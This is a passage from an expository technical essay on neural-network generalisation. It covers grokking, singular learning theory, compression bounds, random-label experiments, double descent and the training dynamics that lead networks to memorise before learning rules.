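A commenter in the same thread pointed out that training and sampling agree only to first order. The commenter also described grokking as a special case, in which about one answer generalises well and has a far higher prior probability than any other, and saw no reason why results on handwritten digits should carry over to it. Treating grokking as a special case weakens the objection to the general theory, but it concedes that random sampling does not describe training on the tasks that provide the cleanest evidence for the complexity argument.

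The conflict is sharper because Mingard and colleagues recorded each network's function when it first fitted all its training data. At that point, a network that will later grok modular addition is still close to guessing on unseen sums. If the rule has the larger share of parameter settings, then training has found a function that random sampling would very rarely produce.

Skalse answered a version of this objection in the comments on his post. He said that memorising solutions take up some share of the parameter settings, so sampling would occasionally find them, and he asked whether their actual frequency differed much from the prediction. But in standard grokking experiments, networks routinely memorise first.

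The 2021 commenter suggested a way out. In small networks, a complex solution might have a broader basin of attraction, meaning that gradient descent reaches it from more starting points, even if fewer settings implement it. Training would then find the simpler solution later by chance, as in Shah's original guess. On this view, counting settings may tell us where training finishes but not where it goes first. (A later section takes up why memorisation tends to come first.)

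### Volume around a single solution

Random sampling can't measure the shares of these solutions because they are probably too small. A hundred million draws can detect a function only if its share is at least about one in 2^27, while the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues suggest that the exponent for modular addition is several thousand. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids the problem by measuring the volume around one solution at a time.

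Take a solution and all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose there is one parameter w and the loss is w². The settings with a loss below ε then lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If d parameters all affect the loss in this way, λ is d/2. A parameter that can change freely without affecting the loss adds nothing.

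Large networks have many such free directions. For example, you can often double the weights into a neuron and shrink those out of it to compensate, without changing any answer. Models with such redundancy are called singular, and their coefficient λ is usually below half the number of parameters. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost as well as the solution.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a spread of belief over parameter settings and multiplies the weight of each by the probability that it gives to the data. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its total weight. As Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, after n examples it is

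free energy = n × training loss + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. Dividing by n gives another expressivity-adjusted loss, with λ as the capacity used and (log n)/n as the penalty per unit.

If a memorising solution and a generalising one have the same training loss, the first term cancels. The region around the generalising solution then outweighs the other by a factor of

n^(λ_mem − λ_gen).

With 3,831 examples and a difference of only 10 between the coefficients, this factor is about 10³⁶. The same difference would offset a training loss 0.022 higher. The loss gap it can offset shrinks as n grows, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so with enough data the solution that fits better wins regardless of its complexity.

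*The generalization phase diagram*, a post in a series on this theory, applies a similar trade-off to the separate parts of a solution. A circuit for regular French verbs is more efficient than one for a single irregular verb because it covers many cases with little machinery. Memorising a training example always remains possible and takes a roughly fixed amount of machinery, so a circuit loses to memorisation if it covers fewer examples with the same amount. The critical dataset size can therefore differ for each part of a task.

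### From volume to compressed size

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that the learning coefficient is also a description length. They constructed a two-part code that gives a hypothesis a shorter code word the more parameter volume it takes up. Finer distinctions cost more bits but save errors in the data part, and the best compromise is to specify the hypothesis to within a loss of about 1/n. A region with that tolerance has a volume of about n^−λ, so naming it takes

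λ log n,

plus smaller terms. This is how much longer the message is than it would be if both sides already knew the true source of the data. The proof assumes that the network can represent the source exactly and that the examples are independent.

In a real network, researchers have to estimate λ. They move the parameters at random around the trained solution, with a weak pull back towards it, and record how much the loss rises on average. If many nearby settings do almost equally well, the loss rises only a little and the estimate is low.

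Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with compressed size in the Pythia language models, an open family with versions saved throughout training. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they reduced the number of values each parameter could take until the loss had risen by 0.5. Versions with a higher coefficient needed more possible values per parameter. The relation was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98, though the fits leave out some of the saved versions.

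This supports treating the coefficient as a measure of complexity, because the two methods have little in common. But it does not compare memorising and generalising solutions at equal loss. The coefficient rose during training, while these models were still learning more about their data. The team also warns that the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

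### The coefficient during grokking

Cullen and colleagues made the more relevant measurement on addition modulo 53. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs, using very small weight decay. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

The network fitted its training data almost at once. Cullen and colleagues estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. It rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The coefficient kept falling for a while after both accuracies levelled off, then reached a plateau. They note that Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had reported similar results in 2023.

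Cullen and colleagues also tracked the average curvature of the loss, an older measure of how flat the loss is around a solution. Curvature rose and fell with the coefficient until the end of grokking, then rose again while the coefficient kept falling. They suggest that the network was still becoming less complex but had become more sensitive in the directions that remained. Curvature alone would therefore have been misleading about the last stage.

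The measured curve fits the complexity argument well. The formulas in the same paper do not. For a network with K hidden neurons and a prime p, they give the final solution a coefficient of

K(3p − 1)/2,

and a memorising solution at most pK/2. With K = 1,024 and p = 53, these come to about 80,900 and 27,100, which would make the rule the more complex of the two. The figures are not really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves most of the parameters out. The final formula also assumes that the neurons have no special relations to one another. If the trained network effectively used only some of its neurons, its coefficient would be lower. To get below 27,100, it would have to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024.

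The experiments suggest that this kind of reduction in complexity is limited. Networks of every width generalised, but their final coefficients rose in proportion to their width. The wider networks had evidently not learned a small network's solution and left the other neurons unused. The rule's complexity may stay fixed as the training set grows, but by this measure it rises with the size of the network.

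Zhang, Shen and colleagues report a much wider gap between the two solutions in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026). They built a simplified learner that represents modular addition as a p × p grid of wave strengths. A memorising solution fills the whole grid, while the rule needs only the diagonal. As a stand-in for the coefficient, they use half the number of non-zero entries, which falls from p²/2 to p/2, or from about 4,700 to about 49 when p = 97. The learner switches from memorising to the rule only because its designers gave it an explicit penalty on non-zero entries. They present it as a source of hypotheses about real networks, and it provides no independent evidence that gradient descent applies such a penalty.

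Singular learning theory also explains little about when the network moves from one solution to the other. The size of the training set stays the same throughout a grokking run, so the free energies of the two solutions do not change. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory to rank the solutions and leave the timing to be explained by the dynamics of training.

### Simple for the network

Skalse mainly objects that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. The learning coefficient depends on how the architecture turns parameters into functions, and one can design architectures in which complex functions occupy a larger volume of parameter space than simple ones. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. The coefficient of each higher power of x is a product of more parameters, up to five for x⁴. He argued that, given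 only the data point (1, 1), this learner would be more likely to learn x⁴ than simpler polynomials that fit equally well.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, was not sure that Skalse had the coefficients in this example right, but he agreed that one could build a learner of this kind. In his view, the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct solution within a particular model, rather than the length of the shortest program for the function.

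The theory guarantees good predictions on average, but only relative to the learner's own prior. Skalse called this guarantee a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because it helps in practice only if the architecture makes the functions we want easy to learn. He also objected that the main theorems concern unlimited data, where classical theory already explains generalisation.

Murfet answered by separating two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, and he thinks the theory comes close to settling it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and there he accepted the criticism. The theory gives the expected error on new cases as roughly

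L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is a second quantity that reflects how much the fit fluctuates. This reduces the question to why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data, which nobody has yet derived.

Skalse's own answer is the simplicity bias of the parameter-function map. He and Murfet's fellow researcher Liam Carroll both expect λ to track simplicity reasonably well in real networks. But the same condition applies to Skalse's answer. Mingard and colleagues found no advantage for their networks on very complex targets, and no learner can beat any other when averaged over all possible targets. In a given architecture, few parameter settings may implement a rule that looks short to us, which could be why the transformers of Power and colleagues never learned x³ + xy² + y.

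## Networks with room for both solutions

If a network can store its whole training set with capacity to spare, its size does not prevent it from memorising. In practice, larger networks often overfit less than smaller ones, although they should overfit more if extra parameters mainly help memorising, as Shah's theory implied. Mingard, Rees and colleagues recall in the supplement to their study of Boolean functions that the statistician Leo Breiman was already asking in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit.

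### Random labels

The experiment that made this objection famous is in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks with the same settings. For a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1.65 million parameters, the results were:

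| Training labels | Weight decay and random cropping | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | On | 100 | 89.1 |
| True | Off | 100 | 85.8 |
| Random | Off | 100 | 9.8 |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the test images right. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95 per cent of the random labels.

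The small Inception network had plenty of room to memorise the random labels, which contain 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. They would take up 3 per cent of its capacity at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, and 13 per cent at Song and Ye's much lower rate.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and gives each input a neuron whose threshold lies just before it. The first input activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on. Setting the output weights in order therefore lets each weight correct the answer for its own input without changing the answers for earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10, this takes about 102,000 weights.

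Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error using the capacity of the whole set of functions that a network can compute. That set was the same for both kinds of labels, but the gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, so no measure that depends only on the architecture can explain the difference. Explicit penalties do not explain it either, since the network still generalised well without them.

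The experiment therefore refutes the idea that networks generalise because they lack room to memorise. Memorising solutions could still be more complex than generalising ones, since a network can fit random labels only by storing them, however complex the solution. With weight decay on, an older design called AlexNet still fitted the true labels but failed to converge on the random ones. This is only weak evidence that memorising solutions are more complex, because it is a single case and the Inception network fitted the random labels with weight decay on.

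### Double descent

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they named double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. If extra parameters only made overfitting easier, test error should keep rising past that size. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the pattern with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the labels made wrong. The same shape can appear over the course of training. It can also appear as the dataset grows, so that more data makes a model worse, which *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows for a linear model.

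A linear model is enough to show where the peak comes from. Suppose the 100 training answers are pure noise, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts each answer as a weighted sum of D features, which are independent, normally distributed random numbers with variance 1, unrelated to the answers. The best prediction for a new input is therefore always 0. With fewer than 100 features, the model uses the weights that fit the training answers most closely. With more than 100, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and the model uses the one with the smallest norm.

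On a new input, the features take fresh random values, so the average squared size of the prediction equals the squared norm of the weights. This is the error that fitting the noise adds. Its expected value is

D / (99 − D) for fewer than 99 features, and

100 / (D − 101) for more than 101.

| Features | Training answers | Added error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Partly fitted | 1.0 |
| 90 | Partly fitted | 10 |
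| 110 | Fitted exactly | 11 |
| 200 | Fitted exactly | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | Fitted exactly | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | Fitted exactly | 0.01 |

With 110 features, there is little choice of weights, so fitting the training data exactly requires large weights whose contributions cancel on the training inputs but not on new ones. With 10,000 features, the model can build each answer from tiny contributions. The last four models all have zero training loss and differ only in the size of their weights. Plotting test error against parameter norm instead of parameter count can therefore give a very different curve. *Omnigrok* (2022) does this for neural networks and finds a simple U shape, which it notes does not conflict with double descent.

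The example assumes that training picks the exact fit with the smallest norm. Linear models do this without any explicit penalty if their weights start at zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that each update adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to every training input. But they warn against treating norm as a general measure of quality. On images of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the norm of the smallest exact fit from 220 to 390 while halving its test error.

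In neural networks, too, the peak seems to depend on which solution training finds. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. At one width near the peak, ordinary training gave an average test loss of 8.66, while guessing evenly among the ten classes gives 2.30. They then kept the architecture and data the same but added noise to the updates and a pull towards small weights, and averaged the predictions of eight such runs. The average had a test loss of 2.30, the same as even guessing, so it made no confident predictions on new images.

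This comparison changes two things at once, because averaging lowers the loss by itself. Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary networks and found that, with 20 per cent random labels, the rise in test error between two widths near the peak disappeared once they used 32 or more networks. With entirely random labels, a rise in test loss remained with 16 networks. In both cases, the number of parameters in each network stayed the same.

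Double descent also does not always occur. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports none over the course of training when all the labels are correct, and a clearer dip in test accuracy when 20 per cent of the labels are wrong than when 10 per cent are. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because standard training practices suppress it.

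### Fitting noise at little cost

In the table above, the model with 10,000 features fits 100 noisy answers exactly, and this hardly worsens its predictions, which is called benign overfitting. That example has no rule to learn, so we add one by giving the model another feature, the signal s, which is +1 or −1, and making each answer s plus noise of variance 1. We also shrink the 10,000 irrelevant features to a hundredth of their size.

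If the model puts a weight w on the signal, it has to produce the leftover part of each answer, y − ws, from the irrelevant features. For each training example, the squares of those features add up to about 1, so storing the leftovers takes a squared norm of about the sum of their squares. The exact fit with the smallest norm therefore minimises

w² + Σ (y − ws)²,

which gives

w = Σ sy / (100 + 1).

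On average this is 0.99, close to the true value of 1. Learning the rule and storing only the noise in the irrelevant features takes a squared norm of about 100, while storing all the answers there would take about 200. The norm is smaller because one unit of weight on the signal accounts for part of every answer.

On new inputs, the stored noise adds about 0.01 to the squared error, and the uncertainty in w adds another 0.01. So the error on new noisy answers is about 1.02, compared with 1 for the perfect rule, even though the model has fitted all the training noise.

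This is again a rule plus exceptions, with the exceptions tied to individual training examples. Peter Bartlett and colleagues found the same structure in linear regression, where a simple part of the fitted function makes the predictions and a "spiky" part stores the noise (as described in Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026).

The noise does little harm here only because it is spread over so many irrelevant directions. With 200 irrelevant features of the same total strength, the stored noise would add about 1 to the error, doubling it. Overfitting in real networks is often not benign. When Zhang and colleagues gave a growing share of CIFAR-10 images random labels, the networks fitted every training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily.

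### A toy network that stores its examples

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked for the two kinds of solution in a very small network. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave it inputs of 10,000 numbers, which they call features. Each feature has a 99.9 per cent chance of being zero. The network compresses the input into two numbers and tries to reconstruct all 10,000 from them. Two numbers define a point on a plane, so one can plot everything the network represents.

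When the network was trained on a few examples, the positions of the 10,000 features showed no clear pattern, but the positions of the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The network had in effect learned a feature for each data point. With 5,000 or more examples, it placed five real features at the corners of a pentagon and mostly left out the rest. With intermediate numbers of examples, neither pattern was clear, and the average test loss rose before falling again.

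With unlimited numerical precision, the polygon could hold any number of examples, provided they have no active features in common. The cost is in the size of the weights. The corners of a polygon with T corners get closer together as T grows, and the network has to separate each from its neighbours. In the simplest construction, this requires a distance r from the centre such that

r² × (1 − cos(2π/T)) ≥ 1,

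so r grows roughly in proportion to T. It is 1.2 for five examples, 6.8 for 30 and 22.5 for 100. Every new example makes all the earlier ones more expensive to store. In the experiments, the distances peaked at around 30 examples and later fell steeply, and the norm of the weights followed the same trend.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same regimes, although his networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn real features. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Jermyn also found that changing the strength of weight decay did not move the transition. The network learned real features once each had occurred about ten times in the data. The theory of Varma and colleagues also predicts a transition that does not depend on the strength of weight decay, so this result is consistent with an explanation based on parameter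 norm, but doesn't establish it. The network may just need examples of a feature in several combinations to distinguish it from the others.

In another test, Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network represented that example separately, alongside four real features, and dropped the fifth feature. A memorised example can therefore displace part of a general solution when space is short.

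This network had very little capacity, so it provides limited evidence about networks with capacity to spare. The bump also appeared when no labels were wrong. Henighan and colleagues suggest that the unavoidable error from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers has the same effect as noise.

### Compressed size instead of parameter count

The main reply to the objection is that the number of parameters is not the description length of the solution they hold. Mingard and colleagues point to pruning, in which researchers remove over 90 per cent of a trained network's parameters and it performs equally well. More directly, one can compress the trained network and put the file size into the error bound that DeMoss and colleagues used. For a network with no training error, leaving out some small terms, the bound is

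test error ≤ √(0.35 × C / n),

where C is the compressed size in bits and n is the number of examples. Wilson stresses that any training method is allowed and that the size of the original network does not enter.

For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, guaranteeing at most 50 per cent error requires compressing the network to 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. The Inception network takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per parameter, so it would have to be compressed almost 1,500-fold. This is difficult but possible if the labels follow a rule. It is impossible with random labels, because a network that fits them must store about 166,000 bits of labels however well it is compressed. The bound then exceeds 100 per cent, so it correctly gives no guarantee.

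Wilson similarly compares real and altered labels using the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model with randomly drawn parameters would produce the training labels. This quantity corresponds directly to a bound of this kind. It fell as the share of altered labels rose, both for an image classifier and for a simpler statistical model that can also fit random labels.

Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and their colleagues extended such bounds to language models in work from 2023 to 2025 that Wilson summarises. They had to deal with a per-token loss that has no upper limit and with tokens that are not independent of each other. The resulting bounds are informative even for models with billions of parameters, so a model that large can still have a proven limit on its overfitting.

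The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that a recent paper on these bounds acknowledges that its own bounds still favour models with fewer parameters, whereas in practice larger models generalise better. Such a bound can certify that a large model has not overfitted, but it cannot explain why the large model generalises better than a small one.

The bounds also work poorly when a network has fitted noise. Suppose 10 per cent of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. Storing the errors takes at least 0.47 bits per example, so the bound cannot fall below √(0.35 × 0.47), or about 40 per cent, however accurate the network is on new cases. Wilson presents the bounds as an account of benign overfitting, and they do cover a network that could have stored noise but found a rule instead. However, a network that has stored a lot of noise harmlessly, as in the linear example,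 has a long description, so the bounds explain little of its accuracy.

Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection. Classical theory has a theorem linking the simplicity of a whole set of functions to generalisation. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of an individual solution, and the three philosophers know of no comparable theorem for that. They discuss compression bounds as a possible exception, but note that these depend on the code used to measure length. The bounds are informative only if the solutions that fit the data are short in that code, which is an assumption about the data.

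The assumption is necessary, but one can check it. By the counting argument for shortest fits, a solution that is short in a code fixed beforehand is very unlikely to fit many examples by luck. No theorem gives a reason to expect that a short solution will exist, and for random labels one almost never does. Some codes do allow short solutions for photographs and text, but that is a fact about the world.

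### Counting only the parameters that matter

A different reply keeps the classical U-shaped curve but counts parameters differently. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, the experimenters first add leaves to a single tree. Once the tree fits the data, it cannot usefully grow further, so they add parameters by averaging over more trees. Test error follows a U or L shape as leaves are added and falls as trees are added. Joining the two curves end to end produces the double descent. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

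They then defined an effective number of parameters that depends on the input. Many models, including all of these, predict with a weighted combination of the training answers. If the weights for an input x are s₁(x), …, sₙ(x), then

effective parameters = n × the average of Σ sᵢ(x)²,

where the average runs over the inputs of interest. A model that averages the k nearest training answers has n/k effective parameters, so relying on a single neighbour takes the maximum for a model of this kind, n.

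In the linear model of pure noise, the effective number of parameters depends on whether it is measured on training inputs or new ones. On the training inputs, every exact fit returns the stored answers, so it uses 100 effective parameters whatever its size. On new inputs, the number is 100 times the added error in the table, or about 1,100 with 110 features and 1 with 10,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on new inputs, all three double descent curves became U-shaped.

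Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure of effective parameters to neural networks by treating each training update as approximately linear and adding the updates up. They trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish cats from dogs. As the networks got wider, the effective number of parameters rose steadily on the training images. On test images, it fell once the networks were large enough to fit the training data.

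Jeffares and colleagues found a similar split during grokking on two small tasks, one with polynomials and one with handwritten digits. As test error fell after the network had fitted its training data, the effective parameter counts on training and test inputs diverged. This happened both in a task where the parameter norm falls late in training and in one where it grows, so the measure may be more reliable than the norm. The method requires squared-error loss and small updates, and they did not apply it to modular addition.

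A model can have a low effective number on new inputs and still need a long description. The linear model with 10,000 features has stored 100 arbitrary answers, which takes many bits, but those answers barely affect its other predictions. The measure therefore supports a weaker claim than the complexity argument's, namely that a large network's behaviour on new inputs can be simple even if the network as a whole is not.

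### Grokking and double descent as one phenomenon

In both grokking and double descent, a network fits its data badly from the point of view of new cases and later, or at a larger size, recovers. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that the two have the same cause. They describe training as a competition among three patterns:

- a heuristic that the network learns fast and that generalises well, as far as it goes
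- memorisation, which comes a little later and generalises badly
- a slow pattern that generalises well and that training eventually prefers.

The share of training examples that each pattern gets right rises along an S-shaped curve with its own speed and ceiling. Changing only the ceilings switches the test accuracy curve between double descent and grokking. If the heuristic covers many cases and the slow pattern is imperfect, test accuracy rises, dips and recovers, as in double descent. Grokking occurs when the heuristic covers very little and the slow pattern is perfect.

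In their replication of the division task modulo 97, the network learned a heuristic of this sort early on, that zero divided by anything is zero, which lifted test accuracy slightly above chance. As it memorised the rest of the table, its accuracy on the other unseen cells dropped below chance. Grokking on this task therefore includes a very small double descent.

Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking would occur as a network grows, with training time held fixed. They trained transformers of different widths on division for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where the networks fitted the training set, and fell again. This matches the prediction, but wider networks may simply learn faster, so more of them finish generalising within 400,000 steps.

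The larger problem is that the model assumes the learning speeds and the eventual preference for the slow pattern. It describes grokking and double descent in the same terms but doesn't explain that preference. Lower complexity is one possible reason, but the model works equally well with any other. The two phenomena also seem to differ in part, because grokking occurs even when every label is correct, whereas the double descent in *Two Speeds of Learning* disappeared without label noise.

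### What a larger network changes

The complexity argument fails when complexity is measured by the size of the network. By that measure, the memorising and generalising solutions in the same network are equally complex, and the largest networks should perform worst. Measures of the solution itself, such as its norm, its compressed size or the share of parameter settings that produce it, can still separate the two.

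That leaves the problem Shah saw in his own theory, that larger networks seem to help the rule more than the table. A common answer is that a larger network can compute everything a smaller one can, so its simplest exact fit is at least as simple. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, this helps only if simpler fits are better. The argument also applies to both solutions, since a larger network may offer simpler ways to compute the rule and to store the table.

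The linear example can go either way. With 10,000 irrelevant features at a hundredth of their size, the model learned a weight of 0.99 on the signal. Adding still more of them, while keeping their total strength fixed, leaves that weight alone and makes the stored noise less harmful. But suppose the 10,000 features keep their full size. Storing an answer then takes a 10,000th of the squared norm it took before, and the cheapest exact fit puts a weight of only

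100 / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01

on the signal. The model still fits every training answer, but it stores nearly all of them case by case and has practically lost the rule. Here Shah's worry is correct: extra parameters have made memorising so cheap that it wins under the same preference for a small norm.

Larger networks therefore favour the rule only when they do not reduce the complexity of memorising too much relative to the complexity of the rule. Parameter count alone cannot determine whether this condition holds, because both models have 10,001 parameters.

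## Why training often memorises first

Parameter norm, compressed size and the share of parameter settings that implement a solution all rank the solutions training could end with, but they don't determine which one it reaches first. Gradient descent can only take small downhill steps from the network's current parameters. Memorising a single answer can lower the loss on its own, whereas one part of a general rule may not lower it until the other parts are in place.

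### One answer at a time, or several parts at once

A simple model shows how this affects which solution is learned first. Suppose a network can raise the score of the right answer in two ways. It can memorise a training example using a separate parameter, whose value is added to the score on that example only. Or it can use a rule with several parameters, whose product is added to the score on every example. All the parameters start at 0.01, and training raises the average score over n examples until each contribution reaches 1.

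A stored answer affects only one example in n, so it grows at a constant rate of 1/n, and the whole table of answers takes about n units of time to learn. Each part of the rule grows at a rate equal to the product of the other parts, which is tiny at first. The rule takes 4.6 units of time to learn with two parts, 99 with three and about 5,000 with four. On 3,831 examples, a three-part rule would therefore be learned long before the table and a four-part rule after it, even though four parameters are far fewer than 3,831. These times show that more data slows memorising and that a rule with more parts takes longer to get started. They don't predict training times for real networks, partly because optimisers such as AdamW rescale small gradients.

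Ali (2026) derived a similar gap for a simplified two-layer attention model in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*. The speed of memorising did not depend on the scale of the starting weights, while the speed of learning a rule that combines two steps was proportional to the square of that scale.

If the delay comes from a missing part, supplying that part should remove it. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested this on addition modulo 113, training on a quarter of the addition table. The network grokked when it received each number as an arbitrary symbol, but when it received each number as a list of cosines and sines, the first ingredient of the circular algorithm, it fitted the training data and generalised at the same time. Writing the numbers in binary also removed the sharp delay for addition but not for multiplication, so the encoding has to suit the operation.

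A network can also take the first layer it needs from a weaker network. Xu and colleagues studied an artificial task in which the answer depends only on whether the first two of 80,000 input numbers have the same sign. An ordinary network fitted its 400 training examples by the fifth epoch but began to generalise only around the 80th. A network with only three hidden neurons cannot exceed 75 per cent accuracy on this task, but its first layer still picks out the two relevant numbers. They proved that a larger network that starts from this layer generalises without delay.

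Induction circuits in language models are a similar case. They continue repeated sequences, so after A B C A B they predict C. One component records which token came before each position, and a second uses that record to find what followed B last time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Catherine Olsson and colleagues built the first component's contribution into the network. With that change, deeper models learned to continue repeated sequences earlier in training, and one-layer models, which otherwise never learn to do this, learned it too.

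### Pope's hypothesis

Pope proposed that general circuits eventually win because more training examples reinforce them. He called a circuit "general" if it gets many training examples right, whether or not it works on new ones. In his example, a network could store two memorised answers in two separate attention heads (the components of a transformer that look up information elsewhere in the input) or in one head that recognises both inputs. Both arrangements only memorise, but two examples reinforce the shared head, while only one reinforces each separate head.

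On this account, separate circuits form more easily, but they then fade because training on all the other examples tends to overwrite them. The network gradually merges them into fewer, more general circuits. In multiplication modulo p, the formula x × y is right when the product is below p, and x × y − p is right when the product is at least p but below 2p. A network could store many answers with a few such formulas before merging them into the full rule.

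The overwriting cannot be essential, because some networks grok without it. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) computed every update from the whole training set, so each update reinforced every stored answer. Of 356 completed runs on modular arithmetic, 297 still generalised. The hypothesis then rests on a rule receiving a gradient from every example, as in the simple model above. This advantage is hard to separate from simplicity, because one circuit that handles a hundred examples also replaces a hundred table entries. Pope himself thought that general circuits are more likely to be simple.

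Pope objects that memorising is easy, and Shah replies that it takes a great many parameters, but both can be right. A lookup table can be quick to learn because its entries are independent, and still take many bits to describe because it has so many entries. So Pope's objection counts against using complexity to explain why networks often memorise first, but not against the claim that memorising takes more bits.

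Pope also pointed to a replication in which the loss on unseen examples began to fall at about step 13,000, while the lowest training loss began to fall only at about step 23,000. Generalisation therefore seemed to begin before it reduced the training loss. Shah agreed that his account did not predict this. A penalty on parameter norm could produce it by shrinking the memorising circuit while the generalising circuit replaced it.

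Shah still preferred his own account for grokking, because grokking is rare and needs an unusual explanation. Modular arithmetic may have just two solutions, the memorised table and the true rule, with nothing useful between them. He thought that in most tasks shallow circuits combine into slightly more general ones, much as Pope described, which would explain why the loss usually falls smoothly.

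### Raising the learning rate

Shah suggested a test in the comments on Pope's post. If generalisation is slow only because the gradients are tiny, then multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 100 once grokking has begun should make the rest of it about 100 times faster. If circuits have to merge one after another, there is no reason to expect this. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, and Pope both tried versions of the experiment:

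| Experimenter and task | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum, addition | 5 or 10 times higher from step 300 | Generalised much sooner |
| Lieberum, addition | 100 times higher | Accuracy collapsed |
| Pope | 10 times higher from step 1,000 | Did not fully generalise |
| Pope | 50 times higher from step 1,000 | Generalised sooner |
| Lieberum, combining permutations | Higher once grokking began | Never helped |
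| Lieberum, division | 5 times higher from the start | Worked very well |
| Lieberum, division | 5 times higher once grokking began | Progress lost |

In the first experiment, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the generalising stage from about 1,700 steps to 150, which Shah called relatively strong evidence for his view. After the later results, he conceded that one cannot simply raise the learning rate tenfold once grokking starts.

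The test does not show that Pope is right either. In his runs, training accuracy fell to the level of test accuracy as soon as the learning rate went up, and the two then rose together for a while. The larger updates had evidently erased much of the memorised solution, so the network was not just finishing the same process faster. The direction of the effect may also depend on the amount of data. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that when the dataset is close to the smallest size that allows generalisation, a low learning rate more often leads to the generalising solution and a high one to memorising.

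### The quickest available gain

A more general view is that gradient descent takes whatever improvement is quickest to reach, even if a simpler solution exists elsewhere. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up from the summer of 2023, argues for this by counting parameters. A solution made of two circuits that each need 10 parameters set correctly, and each lower the loss separately, will be easier to find than a solution with the same loss that needs 20 parameters set correctly at once.

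Suppose that a random guess has a one-in-two chance of setting each parameter correctly. Finding two sets of 10 parameters, one after the other, takes about 2,000 guesses, while finding all 20 at once takes about a million. A solution with only 15 parameters would take about 33,000 guesses if no parameter helped on its own, so guessing would usually find this simpler solution after the one made of two sets of 10.

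A memorising solution can be found one answer at a time. A blind search could fill in the 3,831 training answers for addition modulo 113 with at most 113 guesses each, or about 433,000 in total. Guessing all 72 bits of the Python rule at once would take about 5 × 10²¹ attempts. Gradient descent does find the rule, so partial versions of it must reduce the loss somewhat, but probably much less at first than storing an answer does.

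The write-up also tests a related prediction, that a network with two available solutions of similar complexity will learn both. The experiment combined images of handwritten digits with background patterns so that the digit and the pattern always indicated the same label. The network could have relied on either one alone, but it learned to read digits and to recognise the memorised patterns at similar rates. Learning the second solution helped because the two failed on different images. If each fails on a random 10 per cent of cases, both fail on only 1 per cent. In the same way, a network that has mostly memorised its data can still gain from learning the rule.

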